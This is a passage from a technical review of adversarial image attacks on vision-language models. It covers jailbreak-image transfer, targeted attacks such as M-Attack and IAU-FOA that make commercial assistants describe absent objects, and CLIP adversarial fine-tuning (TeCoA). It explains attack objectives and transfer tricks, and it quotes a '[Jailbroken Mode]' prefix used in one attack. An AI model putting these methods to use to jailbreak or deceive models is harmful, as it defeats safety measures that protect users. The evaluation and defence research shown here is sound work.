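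Li and colleagues (2026) report that their attack, which diverts a model's attention from its safety instructions, transfers to closed models. They computed images on Qwen-VL with a budget of 32/255 and sent them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main text gives success rates of 52.0%, 39.6% and 54.8%, respectively, but the detailed results in the appendix average 17.0%, 29.6% and 34.8%. The highest rate for GPT-4o on any of the appendix's four benchmarks is 18.6%, so 52.0% can't be an average of those results.

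Even the lower figures exceed those for Qi and colleagues' older attack, which averaged between 5.9% and 11.6% on the same models. But Li and colleagues give no rate for an ordinary image on the closed models either. A comparison with another attack is a poor substitute for that baseline, because a jailbreak image can make a model comply less often than it would with no attack, as Cui's team found several times.

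Commercial services may well resize or compress the pictures they receive, which could also stop these images from working. Even on Qwen-VL, the model used to make them, saving the images as high-quality JPEGs cut the success rate from 92% to 6%. Shrinking them by a tenth and enlarging them again instead cut it to 10%.

Neither paper really contradicts the 2024 failures, then, since neither compares its images with harmless ones on the models it claims to have broken.

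### Why text jailbreaks transfer better

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the vast number of possible images makes a single model easy to break but also makes transfer less likely. So many images break a given model that the optimiser can succeed without finding one that exploits a weakness other models share. This would also explain why breaking eight models took no longer than breaking one.

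Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, checked whether the Prismatic models were unusual. They computed text jailbreaks on two of the models at a time and tested them, without any image, on 14 others. Success rates on the other models ranged from 0% to 100%, and some attacks worked as well there as on the original pair. The models share weaknesses that the image attacks had not exploited.

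Their explanation is that all these models take in the same words, whereas each turns a picture into internal vectors in its own way. They illustrate it with two simple networks that compute exactly the same function. The first turns an input into an internal vector φ(x) and outputs w · φ(x). The second does the same calculation in rotated coordinates. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. A change δ made directly to the internal vector shifts the two outputs by

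$$w \cdot \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

where Q is the rotation. If Q is random and the vectors have H dimensions, the best attack on the first network has an average effect of zero on the second, with a typical size of 1/√H of the original. For H = 4,096, a common width for a language model of this size, that is about 1.6%, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way.

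Pixels are inputs too, so the analogy holds only if the connecting network transforms pictures differently in each model. Gupta and colleagues have some evidence that it does. In that network's output, no two of the models they compared represented the same pictures in a similar way. When they optimised the vectors that enter the language model instead of the pixels, the attacks did transfer. Both findings fit the earlier result that changing how the connecting network was trained was enough to stop an image from working. Optimising the vectors isn't a practical attack, though, because nobody can upload them to a chat service.

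It is also unlikely to be the full explanation. In 2024, Rando and colleagues independently failed to transfer image jailbreaks between versions of Chameleon, which handles pictures and text together without a separate connecting network. Images that make an assistant describe something that isn't there also transfer between models much more readily than jailbreaks do, as the next section explains.

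Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, link poor transfer to the fragility of jailbreak images. They computed images for LLaVA-1.5 at 32/255 and found that changing the model's weights by 0.0002 was enough to make an image fail. A different model differs by far more than that. Their method makes the attack rely less on fine detail and on features from the model's early layers. On AdvBench requests, it raised success from 35.2% with plain PGD to 43.8% on LLaVA-1.6, and from 29.8% to 36.0% on Idefics3.

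The query counts reported by Lin and colleagues suggest that each request got up to about 100 tries, which may explain why those starting rates look high for attacks that supposedly don't transfer. In Cui's tests, LLaVA-1.6 complied with 21.4% of AdvBench requests with no attack, so 35.2% over many tries is weak evidence that the image had an effect. The improvement over PGD is a fairer measure, and it is modest.

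### Images built to transfer

The strongest counterexample is UltraBreak, an attack by Cui and colleagues. It uses only one surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B, but restricts the kind of image the optimiser can produce. At every step, the attack randomly moves, rotates and rescales the image, so patterns that depend on exact pixel positions stop working. It also penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. These constraints make it hard to force an exact reply, so the attack rewards output whose word vectors are close to those of the target reply. The resulting images contain shapes resembling letters. The researchers think these shapes transfer because many assistants learn to read text in pictures.

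The attack changes the text too, rewriting each request as a list of steps and telling the model to begin with a phrase such as "[Jailbroken Mode]". The researchers also tested the altered text without an image, and with an image made without the constraints. The table gives success rates in per cent on AdvBench.

| Model | Original request | Altered text, no image | Altered text, unconstrained image | Altered text, constrained image |
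|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (attacked) | 0.4 | 10.2 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 27.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 35.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 9.4 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 92.9 |

On LLaVA-1.6, nearly all of the effect came from the text. On the other three unattacked models, the constrained image had a large effect that the text can't explain. GLM has a different developer and design from the surrogate, so it is not a near-copy. Some of the new replies also had real content. The average StrongREJECT score rose from 0.02 to 0.19 on GLM and from 0.02 to 0.55 on Qwen-VL-Chat.

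The same experiments support the 2024 result for images made by standard optimisation. Without the constraints, the image was much less effective on Qwen2.5-VL and GLM. An image made with Qi and colleagues' method had no effect on average. Five models that it was not optimised against complied with 5.6% of AdvBench requests when shown the image and 6.0% when there was no attack. The failures that Schaeffer's team found therefore seem to come from standard optimisation rather than from images in general, a possibility their caveat left open.

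Transfer to commercial models was weaker. With the altered text and the image together, success rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. All three are small, cheap models. The researchers didn't test the altered text alone on them. Most of the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 requests per model, so a gain of 10 to 14 points would be only five to seven more successful requests.

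The attack had almost no success against two leading models of 2025. The rate rose from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates without an attack look high partly because Cui's team had removed the most harmful requests to avoid a ban from the providers. They attribute the failure to the size gap between these models and their seven-billion-parameter surrogate. In their tests on open models, larger surrogates generally produced images that transferred better, and larger targets were harder to break. They lacked the resources to run the attack on a surrogate of comparable size, so the results for GPT-5 and Claude apply only to attackers with similarly small surrogates.

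## Commercial assistants: describing an image that is not there

A transfer attack can make GPT, Claude and Gemini describe something that isn't in the picture, even though their weights are secret. The attacker picks a source photo, such as a duck on a pond, and a target photo, such as a clock tower. They alter the duck photo until several open image encoders give it nearly the same vectors as the clock tower photo, then upload it to the assistant and ask for a description. If the attack works, the assistant describes a clock tower, although people still see a duck.

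With f₁ to f_M for the encoders, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big[ 1 - \cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_{\text{target}})\big) \Big]$$

The formula contains no question or reply, so the attacker doesn't need a language model, or any contact with the commercial assistant until the image is finished. Shayegani's team hid forbidden subjects in a similar way, but they had access to the encoder that the assistant used. The encoders in commercial assistants are secret, so the attacker uses several open ones and hopes that the secret one encodes the image the same way.

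### From Bard to M-Attack

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Yunqing Zhao and colleagues. In 2023, Zhao's team matched images on CLIP and on BLIP, another open vision-language model, and the resulting images fooled MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. That same year, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues attacked a commercial product, Google's Bard, by looking for weaknesses that several surrogate models share.

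Both attacks almost always fail to make current assistants describe a chosen target. Yuan and colleagues tested them on six commercial models with 100 pairs of photos. Zhao's method succeeded at most 1% of the time, and Dong's never succeeded.

The breakthrough was M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. At every step, the attack cuts a random piece out of the altered picture, enlarges it to full size, and adjusts the picture to move the piece's vector closer to the target's. Like UltraBreak's random shifts and rescaling, this mostly builds up patterns that still work after being moved and enlarged.

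M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images sent to GPT-4o and 78% of those sent to Gemini 2.0, compared with 2% and 0% for the 2023 method. Claude 3.5 was much harder to fool. In a test with crops of widely varying size, the success rates were 90% on GPT-4o, 81% on Gemini and 12% on Claude.

This success came partly from the crops and partly from M-Attack's use of three CLIP encoders at once. When Yuan and colleagues ran it with just one, it succeeded 1% or 2% of the time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. With three, its success rates were 23.4%, 49.2% and 26.8%, respectively.

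Later attacks keep the crops and the group of encoders but try to make the optimisation less erratic. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces M-Attack-V2, which combines many crops at each step because a single random crop gives a noisy estimate of the best direction. On three recent commercial models, M-Attack-V2 did better after 100 steps than the original M-Attack did after 500.

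The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts with a coarse 56-by-56-pixel version of the target and sharpens it in two stages. It also matches vectors from the encoders' middle layers. It takes under two minutes per image on one graphics processor, about four seconds longer than M-Attack.

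### Results on the models of 2026

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large test. Its attack, IAU-FOA, adds two ideas to the basic method. It sorts the picture's patch vectors into ten groups and matches each group to similar ones in the target, giving less weight to groups without a good match. It also brightens, darkens and tints the picture during optimisation, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact colours.

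The surrogates were three CLIP encoders, the small open assistant InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. Each attack ran for 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255. In August 2026, the team sent 1,000 altered images to each of five commercial models and asked for a description of each image in no more than 25 words. They also asked each model to describe the target photo. GPT-4o then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives success rates in per cent. MPCAttack, another method from 2026, combines different kinds of encoder.

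| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Average | 41.7 | 45.2 | 66.7 |

The attack therefore succeeded about two thirds of the time on models whose internals the attacker couldn't inspect. The team had chosen the attack's settings by testing them on six older commercial models, where the average success rate was 75.0%. Real attackers can tune their methods the same way, since anyone can buy access. The five newer models are a fairer test of how well an attack with fixed settings works on models it wasn't tuned on.

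An attack's success doesn't seem to depend on choosing pairs of photos that already look alike. On the six older models, the CLIP similarity between the source and target photos averaged 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failures.

Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. The best way to judge is to compare models under the same attack. M-Attack-V2's success rate fell from 45.4% of images on GPT-5.5 to 24.5–32.3% on the GPT-5.6 models, but only from 72.3% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.9% on Opus 5, and it rose slightly from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash. In tests by Wang and colleagues, all the stronger attacks worked better on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6. OpenAI's gain was also short-lived, since IAU-FOA succeeded more often on every GPT-5.6 model than M-Attack-V2 had on GPT-5.5.

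Letting a model reason before answering makes little difference. Yuan and colleagues found that turning on thinking mode changed their attack's success rate from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the attack corrupts what the model sees before it starts to reason, so further reasoning doesn't recover the original image.

### Smaller changes and simple filters

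These attacks, made without access to the model, need much larger and more noticeable perturbations than white-box attacks on open assistants, which can make the model output a chosen sentence at 1/255 or 2/255. Yuan and colleagues varied the perturbation budget on 100 pairs. The average success rate across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255.

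The images still work fairly well after ordinary processing. Jia and colleagues passed theirs through six filters before sending them to the six older models.

| Filter | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 80.3 |
| Fewer colour levels (4 bits) | 77.8 |
| Total-variation minimisation, which smooths the picture | 73.7 |
| ComDefend, a neural network that cleans images | 61.8 |
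| Median filter over 3 by 3 pixels | 60.5 |
| DISCO, another cleaning network | 58.7 |

The first row is higher than the 75.0% reported for the same models because this test used only 100 pairs, which happened to be easy. M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack also scored about ten points higher on these pairs than on the full 1,000.

A slight blur worked better in tests by Yuan and colleagues. With it, their attack succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-5.4, 22% on Gemini 3 Flash and 29% on Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 43%, 55% and 82% in their other tests on 100 pairs. Cropping away the edges didn't help.

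Both teams tested only attacks that did not account for the defence. An attacker who expected a blur could include it in the optimisation, much as IAU-FOA includes changes of brightness. Neither team measured how much the filters harm descriptions of ordinary photos, so even the blur's apparent success is weak evidence that a company should use it.

### How similar is similar enough?

The 66.7% average depends on counting a similarity score of 0.5 as success. In the judge's instructions, a score of 0.3 to 0.5 means that the two descriptions share a general theme, 0.5 to 0.7 that they have the same subject but differ in perspective or leave out details, 0.7 to 0.8 that their core meaning agrees, and 1 that they are nearly identical. Yuan and colleagues used almost the same instructions and counted successes at four thresholds, with 1,000 pairs per model and a budget of 16/255. The table gives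 success rates in per cent.

| Model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 44.5 | 26.8 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 76.8 | 58.5 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4 | 50.8 | 32.5 | 4.0 |

The same images sent to GPT-5.4 can thus support a headline figure of 75% or 4%. Both are correct, but they measure different levels of success. A score of 0.5 may be enough for someone who wants an assistant to mistake a duck for a building, but getting it to report a particular building, with the right time on the clock, requires a much higher score.

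The 0.9 threshold may also be stricter than it looks. Two accurate descriptions of the same photo can emphasise different things, and Yuan's team did not report how often such a pair would score above 0.9. Without that rate, readers can't treat 3.8% as the share of cases in which the assistant fully accepted the false image.

A check that relies less on the judge gives similar results. The team took up to three nouns from each target's description and looked for them, or their synonyms, in the description of the altered image. On GPT-5.4, at least one appeared 73% of the time, a majority 52% and all 20%. The attack usually conveys the general subject but often loses the details.

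The lowest threshold, 0.3, can also count accidental matches as successes. At that threshold, four older attacks that almost never worked on the commercial models succeeded on 54–68% of images with Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and at 0.5 they still succeeded on 9–16%. Yuan's attack reached 28.0% on Gemma at 0.5, so a large part of that may be accidental too. On the commercial models, the older attacks scored at most 1% at 0.5, so accidental matches barely affect the main results.

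Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) defend 0.3 as the threshold in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*. Three people who didn't know the judge's verdicts decided whether 300 replies matched the intended target, and their majority vote agreed with the judge on 93.7% of the replies. People evidently accept quite loose matches. This supports using 0.3 to measure whether the assistant's description roughly matches the target, but it is much weaker evidence that the attacker can control what the assistant reports.

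The VISTA attack covers parts of the source photo, measures how a model's replies change, and concentrates the perturbation where they changed most. One version uses an open model for this step, and the other sends 121 queries per image to the commercial model under attack. The second version's success rate on GPT-5 was 97% at a threshold of 0.3, 69% at 0.5 and 28% at 0.8. Querying the target raised success by only 4 to 6 points over the first version.

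The paper's most striking claim, that VISTA far outperforms M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, is less secure. At a threshold of 0.3, the paper reports 70% success for VISTA and 9% for M-Attack. But Yuan and colleagues measured 77.0% for M-Attack on the same model with the same threshold, budget and number of steps. The two teams used different groups of surrogates and different samples, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap. Other results agree well across teams. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, three teams reported success rates of 36.9%, 37.9% and 38.3% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4. The 9% therefore probably reflects a problem with that particular test, and VISTA's lead on Claude may be much smaller than it appears.

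Thresholds also matter for interpreting the first results on GPT-6. In tests across a range of attack settings, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on roughly 60–70% of images sent to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, 58–80% sent to GPT-6 Luna, and 91–100% sent to Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jia's team measured 24.5–32.3% for the same attack on GPT-5.6. A looser success criterion could explain the whole difference between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. On GPT-5.4, for example, Yuan's team measured 37.9% for this attack at a threshold of 0.5 and 71.6% at 0.3. The results therefore show that GPT-6 is still vulnerable, but not that it is easier to fool. None of these tests covered Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

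The prompt in all of these studies was a request to describe the picture. Rewording it changed VISTA's success rate by at most 3 points, but this kind of request is the easiest case for the attacker. Yuan and colleagues leave specific questions and longer conversations to future work, and note that their method isn't designed for text-heavy pictures such as screenshots.

### Why false descriptions transfer when most jailbreaks do not

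Schaeffer's team found almost no transfer of jailbreak images between open models, even with eight surrogates. Yet an image computed on three to five open encoders makes Claude or Gemini describe the wrong thing most of the time. Both attacks change pixels and use several surrogates, so the difference in transfer probably comes from the attacks' goals.

Image encoders differ in their internal coordinates, but they all have to distinguish objects such as clock towers and ducks. A perturbation that makes several encoders represent an image as a clock tower is therefore likely to have the same effect on another. The assistant's developers trained it to turn its encoder's output into an accurate description, so it will then describe a clock tower. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the connecting network or the language model.

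Standard optimisation of a jailbreak image has a harder goal, which is to make the language model begin a particular reply. The image vectors that achieve this needn't resemble those of any natural picture, so nothing in another assistant's training makes it respond to them the same way.

Gupta and colleagues tested the general principle on ordinary image classifiers, which have no language model or safety training to complicate the comparison. They made a classifier predict a chosen class either by changing the image's pixels or by changing the numbers inside the network at one of four layers. The altered pixels could also fool other classifiers, but the internal changes transferred little or not at all. Of these, changes at the first layer, closest to the pixels, transferred best.

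This is good evidence that perturbations transfer when they act on an input that different models share. It is only indirect evidence about assistants, because jailbreak images are also made of pixels but fail to transfer, and differences between connecting networks probably explain only part of that failure.

The two kinds of image also respond differently to processing, which fits this explanation. Even light JPEG compression ruined the jailbreak images made by Li, Ren and Zhu, while stronger compression took only about 5 points off IAU-FOA. The techniques that help false descriptions transfer mostly discourage dependence on fine detail. When Jia and colleagues left out the changes in brightness and colour, average success fell from 85.5% to 67.5%. Yuan and colleagues improved transfer to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by weakening the finest patterns in the gradient, although this made little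 difference on Gemini. UltraBreak, the jailbreak attack that transferred best, also suppressed fine detail.

Safety training is a simpler explanation, since an assistant has no reason to refuse to describe a clock tower. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence images that failed to transfer from LLaVA to BLIP-2 involved no harmful request either.

Part of the contrast also comes from the scoring. An image that conveys half of the target's content can pass at a threshold of 0.5, whereas the fixed-sentence tests required an exact match. Success rates fall steeply between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, which suggests that false descriptions also transfer poorly when the attacker needs precision.

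None of these studies ran a direct test, which would keep the surrogates, the budget and the target assistants the same and change only the goal, from a false description to a compliant reply. If shared visual content is what transfers, a testable prediction is that images with a hidden object, like Shayegani's, will transfer to closed assistants better than images optimised to force the first words of a reply.

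## TeCoA: fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images with class labels

Nothing in CLIP's original training rewarded it for staying correct when someone alters the pixels. Adversarial training does, by attacking the model throughout training and adjusting its weights so that it gives the right answer anyway. Mądry and colleagues, who made PGD the benchmark attack, also made it the standard tool for this defence. With θ for the model's weights, training solves

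$$\min_\theta \sum_{i} \; \max_{\|x' - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x', y_i)$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the altered version of each training image, within the budget, that has the highest loss. The defender then chooses weights that make this worst loss as small as possible, which is the outer minimum. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with a few steps of PGD. The model may therefore learn to resist only weak attacks, so a test should use a stronger attack than training did.

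This defence is easier to evaluate than most because it changes only the model's weights. An attacker who has the new weights has the whole defended system, so running AutoAttack on them already attacks the defence.

Ten steps of PGD need ten extra forward and backward passes through the network for every weight update. Repeating CLIP's original training this way would take a lot of computation, so most researchers train the finished model a little further on attacked images, which is called adversarial fine-tuning. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned for two epochs (passes through the training set) on ImageNet, and estimate that this took about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training.

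### Why training on one dataset damages the others

The simplest way to apply adversarial training to CLIP is to add a new output layer to the image encoder, with one output per class, and ignore the text encoder. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for CLIP, explains that standard adversarial training ruins zero-shot classification because it breaks the match between image and text vectors. Training can move the vectors for dog photos anywhere, as long as the new layer can separate them from those for cat photos, while the text vector for "a photo of a dog" stays fixed.

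Keeping the text encoder doesn't remove the problem, because the training set is still narrow. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on unaltered images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from 57.6% to 77.1%, but average accuracy on 16 other datasets fell from 61.5% to 55.8%. When they fine-tuned on attacked images instead, that average fell to 40.3%. About a quarter of this drop in accuracy also occurred when training on unaltered images.

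*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, which introduced the later method PMG-AFT, found the same pattern in the weights. The weights moved further from those of the original model during adversarial fine-tuning than during ordinary fine-tuning.

### The loss and one training step

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed a loss that keeps the text vectors in the training. They called it TeCoA, for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. As Schlarmann and colleagues write it, the loss for an attacked image x′ with correct class y is

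$$L(x', y) = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x'), \psi(t_y))\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\big(\cos(\phi(x'), \psi(t_k))\big)}$$

Here φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder and t_k the sentence for class k, as before. The numerator depends on how similar the attacked image is to the sentence for its own class. The denominator adds up the same quantity for all K classes (1,000 in ImageNet). Lowering the loss pulls the image vector towards the right sentence and away from the wrong ones, as in CLIP's original training, but TeCoA uses one fixed set of class sentences instead of each batch's varied captions.

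One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images. The text encoder stays frozen, so the class vectors are the same at every step.
2. Hold the image encoder's weights fixed and run PGD on each image to raise the loss, within the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the resulting attacked images.
4. Adjust the image encoder's weights to lower that loss.
5. Discard the attacked images. The next step needs new ones, because the old attacks targeted weights that have since changed.

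TeCoA uses unaltered images only as starting points for the attacks. Its loss has no term for these images or for classes outside the training set.

Mao and colleagues trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 for ten epochs on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and only two PGD steps per image. They compared fine-tuning, which changes the encoder's weights, with visual prompt tuning, which leaves the weights fixed and learns an extra input, such as a pattern to add to every image. Visual prompts worked better when the loss did not include text, and fine-tuning worked better when it did. In a later comparison in the PMG-AFT paper, TeCoA with fine-tuning had 27.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255 and 47.0% on unaltered images, against 18.3% and 28.5% with visual prompts.

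Mao and colleagues report that TeCoA raised robust accuracy by more than 31 points on average across ImageNet and 15 datasets not used in fine-tuning. The gain has persisted under stronger attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tested the published model with the first two attacks in AutoAttack, running each for 100 iterations. On 13 unseen datasets, average accuracy at 1/255 was 38.2%, compared with 0.3% for the original ViT-B/32. Accuracy on unaltered images was 50.3%, down from 64.1%. At 4/255, four times the training budget, the model's accuracy was still 9.8%.

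### What the robustness cost

Schlarmann and colleagues also trained TeCoA versions of the larger ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, using ten PGD steps and perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the same two strong attacks.

| Encoder | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, unaltered | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
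| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |

Both versions of TeCoA beat the original CLIP on unaltered ImageNet images because they were trained with ImageNet's labels. On the other datasets, the version trained at 4/255 lost 18.9 points of accuracy on unaltered images and gained 31.9 points under attack. Training at 4/255 instead of 2/255 was a mediocre tradeoff. It lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on unaltered images, raised it by 4.9 points under attacks at 4/255, and lowered it slightly under attacks at 2/255.

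Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a fraction p of all images carry an attack at 4/255 and the rest are unaltered. On the 13 datasets, the version trained at 4/255 gets more images right than the original CLIP only if

$$54.2\,(1-p) + 31.9\,p > 73.1\,(1-p)$$

which requires p to be above 37%. Few services face anything like that. A defender might still choose TeCoA, because a mistake that an attacker has chosen can do far more harm than an ordinary one, but for accuracy alone it would be a poor choice.

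The average also hides large differences between datasets. The next table shows ten of the 13, ordered by how much clean accuracy the version trained at 4/255 lost.

| Dataset | Original CLIP, unaltered | TeCoA, unaltered | TeCoA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 79.2 | 38.4 | 12.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | 62.6 | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| Cars | 77.9 | 37.9 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 71.1 | 50.3 | 21.5 |
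| Aircraft | 31.8 | 11.8 | 2.1 |
| Pets | 93.2 | 76.1 | 55.2 |
| STL-10 (common objects) | 99.3 | 93.4 | 74.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 54.2 | 34.2 |
| Caltech101 (common objects) | 83.3 | 78.4 | 60.9 |
| Tissue samples | 52.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 |

On flowers, satellite photographs and cars, the model's accuracy on unattacked images fell by about 40 points, which was half or more of its original accuracy, and its accuracy under attack was only about 10%. On common objects, accuracy fell by only five or six points, and the model kept most of its accuracy when attacked.

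Schlarmann and colleagues blame the fixed set of sentences in the loss. Training holds attacked images close to ImageNet's class sentences, but nothing stops it from moving them away from the sentences for a particular flower or car. They measured how far fine-tuning had moved the encoder's vectors for unaltered ImageNet images. For the version trained at 4/255, the average squared distance from the original vectors was 293, about a third of the 904 that an attack at 4/255 causes in undefended CLIP.

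### Less response to small changes

Xing and colleagues offer a different account of the cost. They added random noise n to unaltered images and measured how far the vector moved, relative to its length:

$$\tau = \frac{\|\phi(x+n) - \phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}$$

Adversarial fine-tuning reduced τ by orders of magnitude on images from 16 datasets, while fine-tuning on unaltered images reduced it only somewhat. They believe that this insensitivity is the main way adversarially fine-tuned encoders resist attacks, and that it also makes them less expressive. They recommend using adversarial fine-tuning sparingly on models like CLIP, which have already learned a lot from other data.

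If they are right, part of the drop in accuracy on clean images is unavoidable. An encoder that barely responds to small changes in the pixels may also miss small differences that matter, such as the headlight shape that distinguishes two car models.

The results for individual datasets suggest that this is not the main problem, however. Telling breeds of dog and cat apart also depends on small details, yet accuracy on pets fell by 17 points, not 40. Accuracy on ImageNet, which includes more than 100 breeds of dog, didn't fall at all. Satellite photographs only have to be sorted into ten broad types of land, yet accuracy on them collapsed. Flowers, cars and satellite photographs have few close counterparts among ImageNet's classes, whereas pets and common objects have many. A dataset's distance from the training classes therefore predicts its loss of accuracy better than the level of detail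 it requires. Random noise is also an imperfect test of expressiveness, since an encoder could learn to ignore noise and still respond to small details such as a car's headlight.

Insensitivity may come with any robust encoder, but a better method could reduce the damage to unfamiliar classes by using broader training data or a different loss.

### Why one method has so many scores

TeCoA trained and tested at 4/255 scored 31.9% in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests and 10.0% in Xing and colleagues'. The two figures don't measure the same thing, although both are averages over datasets that the fine-tuning hadn't used. The table lists these and other published averages for TeCoA, in per cent.

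| Study | Encoder | Training data and budget | Test attack | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Two APGD attacks, 4/255 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet, 4/255 | Ten-step PGD, 4/255 | 35.6 | 10.0 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet, 1/255 | Two APGD attacks, 1/255 | 50.3 | 38.2 |
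| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Ten-step PGD, 1/255 | 40.3 | 26.5 |
| PMG-AFT paper | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Ten-step PGD, 1/255 | 47.0 | 27.0 |
| PMG-AFT paper | ViT-B/32 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 47.0 | 10.3 |

The difference in attacks can't explain the gap between 31.9% and 10.0%, because Xing and colleagues used the weaker attack and still measured the lower accuracy. In the last two rows, replacing ten-step PGD with AutoAttack lowered accuracy from 27.0% to 10.3% on the same model with the same budget, so a stronger attack would probably have lowered Xing and colleagues' 10.0% further.

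The choice of test datasets explains a little of the gap. Eleven datasets appear in both studies, and on those alone the averages are 30.8% and 12.9%. The result on one of the eleven, the tissue samples, is suspect because TeCoA does no better than guessing between the two classes even on unaltered images. A model that gives nearly every image the same answer is very hard to attack but useless for diagnosis. In Xing and colleagues' test, accuracy on attacked tissue samples was 44.1%. Without that dataset, their overall average falls from 10.0% to 7.8%.

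Most of the gap must then come from the encoder, the training and how each team prepared the images. Encoder size clearly matters. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained encoders at 4/255 with their own label-free method (covered in the next section), the average at 4/255 was 21.9% for ViT-B/32 and 32.4% for ViT-L/14.

The training set probably matters as much. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), TinyImageNet has 100,000 images, each reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, in 200 classes. ImageNet has more than ten times as many images, five times as many classes, and much more detailed pictures. With ViT-B/32 and a training budget of 1/255, TeCoA's average accuracy under strong attacks was 38.2% when trained on ImageNet and 10.3% when trained on TinyImageNet. The averages cover different datasets, but that is unlikely to explain a 28-point gap.

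Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the CIFAR images at their original size of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives the attacker 3,072 values to change. Xing and colleagues enlarged the images first, as CLIP's standard procedure does, which gives the attacker 150,528 values and therefore far more freedom under the same budget. This probably explains some of the difference in CIFAR-10 accuracy at 4/255, which was 37.1% in the Schlarmann study and 11.7% in the Xing study. Xing and colleagues also mention that image preparation strongly affects fine-tuned models on small images.

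A robust accuracy for TeCoA is therefore useful only when compared with another figure from the same study. Comparing the best number from one paper with the baseline from another can easily produce a 20-point gain that has nothing to do with the new method.

### What later methods add

PMG-AFT, from 2024, tries to prevent forgetting by consulting the original CLIP throughout training. It keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two terms:

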